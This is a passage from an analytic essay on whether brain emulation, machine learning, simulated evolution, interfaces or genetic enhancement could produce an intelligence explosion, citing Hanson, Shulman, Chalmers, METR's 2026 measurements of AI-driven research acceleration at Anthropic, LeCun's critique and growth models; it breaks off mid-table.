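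According to LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed editability among the advantages of machine intelligence, along with duplicability, greater speed and the ability to coordinate goals. Engineers can change any number in an emulation, but it resembles a very long program with no comments and meaningless variable names. A reader of Bryan Caplan's 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book thought that anyone able to emulate a brain would also know how to remove its self-awareness and keep the intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be removed to do this while leaving the rest working. The reader answered that there would be unlimited emulations to experiment on.

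People might run the first emulation without knowing what to edit to make it more intelligent. But they could then record the activity of every neuron in the model, change one neuron, and run the same minute again from exactly the same state. Such experiments might eventually produce a theory of how brains think.

Such a theory would have uses beyond editing emulations. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* points out that an AI that borrows only a few key insights from the brain might be very unlike a human. If the borrowed principles worked better in a different design, engineers would presumably stop using the emulation and develop that design. Emulation would then have led to AI+, as Chalmers's repair requires.

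### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson argues that copyable workers would transform the economy even if no machine ever became more intelligent than a person. He divides economic history into eras of steady growth. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, and world output now doubles about every 15 years. Growth became roughly 250 times faster with farming and then another 60 times faster with industry.

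He infers that after another such jump, the economy would double every week to month. His own factors give a slower rate, since dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks and dividing it by 60 gives about three months. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times as big after a year, while one that doubles every three months is 16 times as big.

*Brain emulation economies* (2015), a short paper by Hanson, explains why emulations could cause such a jump. A firm today can buy machines much faster than society can raise and educate people to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. In a common textbook model,

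output = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent on labour reflects the fact that workers in rich countries receive about two-thirds of all income. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. If factories can make workers as well as machines, the economy can keep doubling without any new technology until it runs short of land or raw materials, which Hanson thinks would take a long time.

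How fast the economy doubles depends on how quickly factories can reproduce themselves and their workers. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson uses 3D printers as a guide. Some can print about half of their own components in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. He assumes a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book. In a later talk, summarized in Foresight Institute's *What if cheap emulations* (2023), he still expects the transition to an emulation economy to take less than a decade.

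Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He thought hundreds of bottlenecks would slow growth, including zoning laws, regulation, natural resources and any crucial task that emulations did badly and people had to do at human speed. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the annual growth rate. In a follow-up for Econlib, he wrote that the economy would never double in a year, let alone a month. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year.

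In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that Caplan seemed to accept both the growth models and that growth rates had twice jumped by a factor of more than fifty, yet couldn't see the growth rate even doubling, because of bottlenecks. Caplan's "never" seems too strong, since a farmer in 1500 could have listed many bottlenecks that seemed to rule out today's growth.

Caplan has a stronger case when he doubts the one-month figure. A printer that makes half of its own parts doesn't make computer chips, which an emulation economy would need most. A modern chip factory takes years to build. Emulated engineers might build one much faster, but the printer doesn't show how much faster. The pattern of past eras doesn't help much either, since it consists of two jumps. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that science makes progress by finding mechanisms, and that past eras can't show how fast the next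 one will go. Hanson does have a mechanism, in which labour would grow along with capital. This is a good reason to expect faster growth, but it doesn't establish a rate.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson writes that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted nearly everything in *The Age of Em* about what cheap emulations would do, but disagreed about how likely they are to be the next big change.

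Another commenter on Caplan's review asked what the emulations would produce. Hanson answered that they would have a subsistence economy, which mostly produces what its members need to survive. For emulations, this means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. As copies multiplied, wages would fall until they just covered the cost of running an emulation. So when the economy doubled, there would be roughly twice as many emulations running on twice as much hardware, and none would have to be richer or more intelligent than before.

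### Copies that improve emulation

In a 2008 blog post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman argued that emulated workers could start an intelligence explosion if they worked on emulation itself. He uses three quantities. The stock of knowledge *s* is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the software, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

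d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Efficiency depends on knowledge, so each improvement in the software lets the same hardware run more researchers, who make further improvements.

For example, suppose that halving the cost of running an emulation takes 10,000 researcher-years. A project with enough hardware for a thousand emulated researchers would need ten years. If a government gave the project enough server farms to run a million, the same work would take less than four days, assuming it needed no slow experiments and a million researchers could divide it among themselves. The same hardware could then run two million. The speed of later halvings would depend on how much harder each was than the last, as in any process of self-improvement.

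There must be some minimum amount of computation that can reproduce what a brain does. Shulman quotes Hanson's expectation that engineers would easily reduce the computation by several orders of magnitude at first, but that further reductions would soon become hard to find. More hardware would help them reach the minimum sooner but wouldn't lower it. Running an emulated researcher with less computation also wouldn't make the researcher more intelligent. Shulman's scenario is closer to what Chalmers calls a "population explosion", a rapid increase in the number of artificial AI researchers. It would become an intelligence explosion only if those researchers also found ways to make better minds, which Shulman expected such a huge workforce to do.

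### Cooperating copies

Shulman (2010) argues that copies of the same person might also cooperate much better than different people. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. A member would accept deletion after an hour's work because another copy would carry on. Some people might agree to be copied and deleted in this way. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere.

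A superorganism's managers would have unusually good reason to trust its members. They could test one copy's loyalty exhaustively, rely on every other copy made from the same saved state, and replace each copy before its values drifted. Shulman thought that in a market where wages barely covered the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms outbid emulations that cared about their own survival. Superorganisms might eventually make up most of the population.

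Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would easily secure most of the same gains, since an emulation could agree to the terms of its life before anyone created it. Organisms and firms share values fairly well on a small scale, but species and nations share them much less, which suggests shared values are hard to maintain. He also pointed out that copies which adapt to different tasks may have no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind.

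For research, this last objection seems the most serious. In Shulman's account, managers can save a new state after a copy learns something useful, so they need not lose everything. But if one copy spends a year on chemistry and another on chip design, there may be no way to make a third that knows both. A thousand copies of one scientist would also tend to have the same ideas and miss the same mistakes. Even if they trusted one another completely, they might be worse at discovery than a thousand different scientists who argue.

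### Is human intelligence a limit?

All of this assumes that intelligence above the human level can be reached. An opponent of the extension premise might say that people are already about as intelligent as a system can be. Or human intelligence might be a local maximum, where any small change reduces intelligence even if very different systems could be more intelligent. Humans might also be able to create intelligence up to their own level but no higher.

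Chalmers finds none of these very plausible. Physics and the principles of computation may set some limit on intelligence, but he sees little reason to think human brains are close to it, and it would be surprising if evolution had only recently happened to reach it. He thinks human intelligence is unlikely to be a local maximum because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, and every one of them would have to reduce intelligence. Designers can also "leap" to a promising design that is quite different from the current one, which evolution cannot do.

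The reply that there are many ways to change a brain is weaker than it looks, because human brains aren't a random point among possible minds. Natural selection has been trying small changes for hundreds of millions of years and keeping the useful ones. A better reply is that selection favoured surviving offspring rather than intelligence. A brain that needed five times as much food, or a head too big for the birth canal, would have been a disadvantage even if it came with more intelligence. Those limits don't apply to an emulation, so some changes that evolution rejected may now be improvements. Nobody knows whether adding neurons to an adult mind would make it more intelligent or harm it.

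Switching to a very different design also requires some idea of which design to aim for. Someone who can copy brains but doesn't understand them can only try small changes and keep what works. So if human intelligence is a local maximum, that would be a much bigger problem for people who edit emulations than for people who build a different kind of mind.

### What emulation gives by itself

The outcomes are easy to confuse because they all involve something growing very fast. The table sorts them by what grows.

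| Use of emulations | What grows | What it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Running them on faster hardware that people have built | Speed, once | A jump in speed, but no explosion |
| Having fast emulations design faster chips for themselves | Speed, repeatedly | A speed explosion, for as long as chip-making keeps up |
| Copying trained workers | The workforce and its output | Fast economic growth |
| Having copies make emulation cheaper | The number of researchers per chip | Fast growth in research |
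| Forming superorganisms | Trust and productivity | Fast economic growth, at most |
| Editing emulations that then find better edits | Intelligence | An intelligence explosion |
| Having emulated researchers find an extendible method | The intelligence of some other kind of AI | An intelligence explosion by another route |

A group of copies would count as AI+ in the relevant sense only if it could design a more capable successor, and adding more copies might not be enough for that. Someone might object that a million well-coordinated copies would together be more intelligent than any human, and so would already be AI+. By that standard, a large university may also be AI+, except that it isn't artificial, and it hasn't set off an intelligence explosion.

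Emulation alone gives human-level AI in large numbers, running as fast as the hardware allows. This could completely change the world economy, but it is not enough for an intelligence explosion. That also requires either an edit that raises intelligence and leads to further edits, or a different method that people can extend.

Emulations would be very good at looking for an extendible method. A million emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed would do a billion years of thinking in a year, though by Hanson's estimates they would need as much hardware as a billion emulations at normal speed, and they would still have to wait for their experiments. Shulman (2012) similarly suggests in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that emulations could create more capable successors "if computation was abundant". With enough hardware, Chalmers's repair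 is reasonable, provided that an extendible method exists and human-level minds can find it. But if human-level minds can find it, ordinary human researchers might do so first, without brain emulation.

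## Routes to superhuman intelligence that copy no brain

Researchers could try to exceed human intelligence in several ways without copying a brain. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) lists more intelligent computers, networks, interfaces and biological improvement. He saw having several routes as a reason for confidence, though he noted that all except biological improvement depend largely on better hardware. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) also includes "fine-grained distributed systems", which are roughly large numbers of small connected devices.

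Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar list, which *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises as artificial intelligence, whole-brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that programmers might build AI by borrowing a few of the brain's principles (he called the result neuromorphic AI), working from mathematics with little help from biology, or relying on brute computing force. He also thought that people trying to emulate a brain would probably learn enough to build neuromorphic AI before they finished.

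A route can produce a fast explosion only if people or machines can keep extending it and each cycle is short. A cycle is the time from one generation of minds until the next is ready to do design work. Cycle lengths range from weeks to decades, depending on the route.

### Machine learning

Engineers make language models without scanning a brain at any stage. They start with a neural network whose billions of adjustable numbers have random values, feed it text, and have it assign probabilities to the next word. An algorithm then works out how much each number contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the network predicts text very well. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests. The training algorithm makes whatever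 led to a success more likely.

The first stage trains the model to imitate text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning can then take it beyond human ability at tasks where success is easy to check. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. After three days it won 100 games to nil against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But designing better minds involves a lot of research ideas, and there is no rule for deciding whether an idea was worth pursuing, as there is for deciding who has won a game of Go.

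Machine learning is the clearest example of an extendible method. Engineers can apply the same procedure to a larger network with more data and computing power, and they can reuse every improvement to the procedure when they train the next model. The cycle is also short. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A new model counts as a cycle in Good's sense only if an older model helped design it, and older models do now help.

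Anthropic has begun to lengthen the cycle on purpose. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on later models, except for safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### Simulated evolution

The extreme case of brute force is AIXI, a mathematical recipe for a superintelligent agent. Bostrom says it would need a physically impossible amount of computing power. Artificial evolution is a less extreme form of brute force. A computer makes many variants of a program, scores each one on a test (the fitness function), discards the worst and makes altered copies of the best. If this process ever reached the human level, there would be no obvious reason for it to stop there, because people could make the test harder and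 keep the process running. Each generation takes only as long as the test, which may be seconds for a small program.

Simulating evolution might take too much computation, because it could need many generations with many creatures in each. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* quotes an estimate from Bostrom of 10^30 to 10^40 FLOPS-years, somewhat lower than the one Bostrom made with Shulman. One FLOPS-year is the work of a computer that does one calculation a second for a year. The participant reckoned that $500 billion would buy about 10^20 FLOPS-years, which is too few by ten to twenty orders of magnitude.

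The gap may be smaller than that. Natural selection takes an animal's whole lifetime to test its fitness, and the result is noisy, while a well-designed test might do as well in an hour. The participant thought this could save about five orders of magnitude. Another participant replied that the estimate covers only the neurons. Running the tests would take extra computing power, and someone would have to invent them first. Nobody knows which series of problems would favour general intelligence over a collection of special tricks. This seems to me the harder problem, because more computing power would not solve it.

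Engineers already use evolution on a smaller scale. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and an evolutionary procedure keeps the versions that score best. One of its discoveries sped up an important step in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The language models replace random mutation, so the system relies on machine learning at least as much as on evolution.

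### Interfaces and networks

Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence might well be easier than building AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems and engineers would only have to build on the human mind. He pointed out that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time.

A brain-computer interface records brain activity through electrodes and uses software to infer what the person is trying to do. So far it has mainly helped people with paralysis. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. That is a major gain for someone who cannot speak, but ordinary conversation runs at about 150. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that implants would do much for healthy people, since the eyes already deliver information faster than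 the brain can use it.

When an implant connects a brain to a computer, engineers can improve the computer every year. Improving the implant takes years of surgical trials, and the brain stays the same. If the computer does more of the thinking over time, the pair may become superhuman, but the pair will then depend on progress in AI, and the person may slow it down.

Something like this happened in chess. In 1993 Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter tournaments, to see what the combination could do. Organisers tried it, and in 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online event against grandmasters who had their own computers. But the programs kept improving, and a human partner now adds little or nothing to the best of them.

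Larger networks of people and machines have the advantage of already existing. Vinge thought the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list and might bring about the singularity first. More than thirty years later, it has surely sped up research, but it has not become a mind and still relies on people of ordinary intelligence for its ideas. People can extend a network by adding members or giving them better tools, but each new member adds coordination work, and institutions often take years to change their habits. Improvement can be much faster when most of the members are AI systems, but the network is then mainly a way of using machine learning.

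### Biological enhancement

Drugs are the simplest way to change a brain. Existing stimulants mostly help people stay awake and concentrate, and above the best dose they make thinking worse. Each further gain would therefore need a new drug, which usually takes ten years or more to get from the laboratory to patients.

Genetic selection is easier to extend. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the embryos' genomes, and implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence. In a 2014 paper, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the relevant genetic differences between siblings have a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives

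1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

Choosing the best of a hundred embryos would gain about 18.8 IQ points, only about seven more than choosing the best of ten. These figures hold only if geneticists can predict intelligence perfectly. In 2019, Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing among ten embryos with the predictors then available would gain about 2.5 points.

Repeated selection could go much further. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that choosing one embryo in ten for five generations would raise IQ by up to 65 points, though IQ scores no longer mean very much at that level. The resulting people might well be more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. But at 25 years each, five generations would take 125 years, and the later ones would take as long as the first, because more intelligent parents could not make their children grow up faster. In Yudkowsky's series, by contrast, each interval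 is half as long as the one before.

Suppose each generation of enhanced people is 50 per cent better at research than its parents. After four generations, or about a century, they would be about five times as good as the people who started. Now suppose an AI system improves by only 5 per cent in each cycle, but a cycle takes three months. It would achieve the same fivefold gain in a little over eight years. Both calculations assume that the percentage gains stay constant, which may not be true, but they show how a route can lead to superhuman minds without an intelligence explosion.

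Scientists have grown mouse eggs from stem cells. If they could do the same with human cells, they might finish part of the process sooner by breeding several generations in a dish before anyone was born. A single child would then have the whole gain of five generations. She would still need about twenty years to grow up and study before she could improve on the method.

An enhanced researcher could also work on AI instead of further biological enhancement. Bostrom expected enhanced people to make faster progress in computer science, so machines would surpass them sooner. He found this indirect path perhaps the most attractive, because more competent people would be in charge of the transition. Biological enhancement might therefore lead to an intelligence explosion, but the rapid gains would happen in machines.

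### What experts expected in 2013

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the full results of the survey in which experts split over emulation's contribution to human-level AI. It shows researchers' views of the various approaches just before machine learning came to dominate the field. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. About 170 answered, and many of them chose several approaches.

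| Approach | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|
| The scientific study of cognition | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Methods borrowed from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Emulation | 29.0% |
| Artificial evolution | 29.0% |

Support for emulation differed sharply, from 0 per cent among the most cited AI researchers to 46 per cent at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, but only 29 of the 100 most cited researchers replied. Müller and Bostrom had helped to organise the conferences, which took place in Oxford, so the people there may have been unusually interested in Bostrom's questions.

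Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets came fourth, fifth and sixth in the survey, which did not ask about combinations. Modern language models combine all three, and none of the three requires a model of a brain. The respondents gave their opinions before the main evidence came in, so the survey doesn't show which route is ahead now.

Müller and Bostrom also reprint an older poll, from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, that shows how naturally people connected AI with brain science. One of its questions was when "we" would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. About half of the 89 people who answered chose a hundred years or more, or never. Even if they were right about the brain, we couldn't infer from their answers when a machine would be able to do the same thinking without copying it.

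### What machine learning can now do

Some of the clearest recent progress is in tasks that AI researchers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024. Fifteen months later they had saturated the test, meaning that they scored too high for it to distinguish good systems from better ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the same pattern more widely, with tests that their designers expected to last for years saturating in months.

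METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure meant to last longer. Its staff time skilled people on a range of tasks, see which ones a model completes, and estimate the task length at which the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. They call this length the model's time horizon. Time horizons rose from about 2 seconds in 2019 to about 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia, which makes data visualisations.

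METR regards horizon estimates above 16 hours as unreliable because finding the task length at which a model fails half the time requires tasks that it often fails. If a model completes nearly every task the evaluators have, they can tell that its horizon is long but not how long. METR therefore put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, at "at least" 16 hours. The figure measures how long a person would need for the tasks, not how long the model can work unattended, and a model that fails half the time still needs someone to notice when it has failed.

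### How much AI research AI does

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks of research tasks may not reflect how far companies have automated their own research. Better evidence has to come from inside the companies, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *When AI Builds AI* that the public depends almost entirely on what those companies choose to release.

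Anthropic released a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work in August was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

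IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the company arrived at these figures. Staff collected about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels, 378 of them at the most specific. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the grade, so Claude models were assessing Claude's own work. Since well over half of the work was at AL3, slightly too generous grading at the line between AL3 and AL4 could have raised the 26 per cent considerably. The rise since February is probably too large to come from grading alone, but some of it may be tasks that moved from just below the line to just above it.

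The index also measures a share of the work, which is different from a gain in speed. If the tasks that Claude leads once took up 26 per cent of everyone's time and now took none, the whole would go faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Claude speeds up much of the remaining work too, so the real gain could be larger. But the work people still have to do often limits that gain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now spend so much effort checking Claude's code that review has become the bottleneck. A reader commenting on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that if writing code was half the job and the other half cannot go any faster, even free and instant code can only double the output. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

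OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had still needed a person to step in.

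Outside researchers have found much the same weakness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have since trained better models. Still, the study suggests that AI agents can be able to run experiments without being able to produce research an expert would accept, and an intelligence explosion without people would require both abilities.

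### Whether Anthropic's research has sped up

The most thorough outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had eleven weeks' access to the company's internal data and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), held about fifteen interviews. They compared how fast the models' scores on a combined index of many benchmarks rose before and after October 2025. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

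METR attributes about 80 per cent of this acceleration to AI, a figure it says is a guess. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 without AI, and AI added the other 0.8.

There are also good reasons to be careful with the main figure. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowers it to 1.4. Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the report alarming, accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore relies on unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go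 faster. METR's reviewers may well be right, but nobody outside can check their conclusions without that evidence.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. But METR thought the index might underestimate progress if companies soon automate more of their research.

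Anthropic staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, where users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual staff do. In May it had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed (METR 2026). People are also poor judges of their own speed. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

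Anthropic was slower than METR to accept that its pace had doubled, which its safety policy treats as a warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August described AI's effect on that pace as "not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Mowshowitz reports that September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a factor of at least 1.5, and Infobae reports that the one for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that July's models had already crossed the threshold.

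Anthropic changed its position on 10 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market listing filing, in which it says it has met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a model and the other about where the research is going. But the earlier finding of no doubling is no longer a safe argument against acceleration.

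AI systems do not yet design their successors alone. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet by itself make the most important contributions to training a model. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wrote on 30 November that today's AI cannot build its successor without people but may be able to in the near future. Whether or not the present gains compound, they show that AI developed without brain scans already helps to build later AI. Neither emulation nor biological enhancement has reached that point.

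### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence. He repeated this view in September 2026, when most of the evidence above was already public.

One of his arguments is about errors. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere it cannot recover from, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still good at the end is

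P = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

The weak part of LeCun's formula is its assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake. A model can run its program, see it fail and fix the error. If recovery were impossible, an error rate of one in a thousand tokens would make long tasks hopeless, because an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 37 per cent of the time and one of 10,000 tokens less than once in 20,000 attempts. METR's long time horizons would be very hard to explain if the formula described how models work today.

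His argument about data is harder to answer. By the age of four a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, that comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes

This is roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model, and it is full of information about how objects move, fall and break that people seldom write down. LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours. One might reply that much of what a child sees is repetitive, and that a machine could be good at AI research without being able to drive, since most of the work happens in text and code. This seems right for software, but less clearly so for building chip factories and running laboratories, and an AI that was weak at those would still need people.

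LeCun's alternative is a machine with a world model, a part that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if the machine did something else. In his proposed design, called a joint embedding predictive architecture, a neural network learns from video and other data to predict an abstract summary of the next scene rather than every pixel. The summary can leave out details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. The machine can then compare possible actions by their predicted results and choose the best.

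LeCun's plan is all machine learning. Engineers would train different networks on different data, without slicing a brain or tracing its wiring. Like many AI researchers, he takes inspiration from how children and animals learn, but this doesn't require copying a brain. If he is right, today's leading companies are taking the wrong approach and human-level AI may take longer, but emulation is no more necessary than before. A critic who thinks language models will fail, and concludes that only copying a brain will work, also has to rule out world models, artificial evolution and anything else people may invent. Landgrebe and Smith at least attempt this, while LeCun doesn't and has no reason to.

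Language models might help build the systems that replace them. Chalmers allowed that emulation could lead to AI+ by helping researchers find an extendible method, even if emulation is not one itself. Similarly, a language model that can write code and run experiments could help researchers develop LeCun's design, even if he is right that there are things language models will never understand.

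## What self-improvement needs in order to accelerate, by any route

An AI system could help build a better successor without starting an intelligence explosion. The gains might start small and shrink with each successor, so that the series levels off a little above the human level. The third premise of Chalmers's argument, the amplification premise, is instead that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters. Whether this is true depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Economists have a standard way of modelling this, which applies to both emulated brains and trained networks.

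### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers calls the first system that is more intelligent than its creator AI₁, and the creator, whether human or artificial, AI₀. The gap between them counts as one significant step. AI₁ can then create an AI₂ that is at least one step more intelligent than itself, AI₂ can create an AI₃, and so on. If each step multiplies intelligence by a fixed ratio, enough steps will reach any level. If each step is 10 per cent and superintelligence is defined as 100 times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 steps, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

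Most of this is true by definition. The substantive assumption is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in designers' intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in their skill at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks an opponent's most promising move is to deny it. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10 per cent increase leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then keep rising for ever but gain only about 21 per cent in total.

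The thesis only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and for as many generations as superintelligence requires. But whether it holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Intelligence that grows by 10 per cent per generation on one scale grows by a fixed amount per generation on a logarithmic one, which looks like steady progress. Chalmers answers that we should consider only scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence. This is not much help, because few people have any intuition about what would count as twice as intelligent as Einstein.

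### The argument without intelligence

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, so Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that doesn't assume it is. This version needs two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* is self-amplifying, which means that an increase in *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. *H* is a capacity people care about, and a large enough increase in *G* always produces some increase in *H*. If people can create a system with more *G* than they have, then absent defeaters, both *G* and *H* will explode.

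*G* might be programming ability, for example, and *H* some kind of scientific reasoning. The link between them can be quite loose. If a hundredfold gain in reasoning requires a thousandfold gain in programming, the process needs 73 generations of 10 per cent gains in programming instead of 49. The designers may not even need to have *H* themselves, since a brilliant but miserable designer of minds could still know how to create happy ones.

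Neither version mentions brains. The designers could be emulations, trained networks or teams of genetically enhanced people, as long as each can give its successor more *G* than it has itself. Perfectly copying a brain doesn't meet this condition, because the copy has exactly as much *G* as the original.

The evidence for proportionality is thin. Chalmers points out that Alan Turing designed a computer while an average person would have designed nothing of importance, though the difference in their design ability was relatively small. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns will stay high through dozens of generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, and that it isn't obvious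 that the machines Turing designed could design anything. These objections seem right. A better test is how much research has improved technologies over decades.

### A growth equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Leaving out a constant, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

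Here *A* is the level of the technology. For AI, they take it to be the efficiency of the algorithms, so that *A* doubles when engineers can train an equally capable model with half the computation. *L* is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) says how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and β (beta) says how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

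growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ / *A*^β

If β is 1 and the research effort never changes, each doubling of *A* takes twice as long as the one before. Human institutions have mostly avoided this slowdown by hiring more researchers. AI could avoid it differently, by doing the research itself. Suppose that AI supplies all the effort and that the effort grows in proportion to *A*. Then *A* can take the place of *L* in the equation:

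growth rate of *A* = *A*^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses β = 1 and a first doubling time of one year.

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
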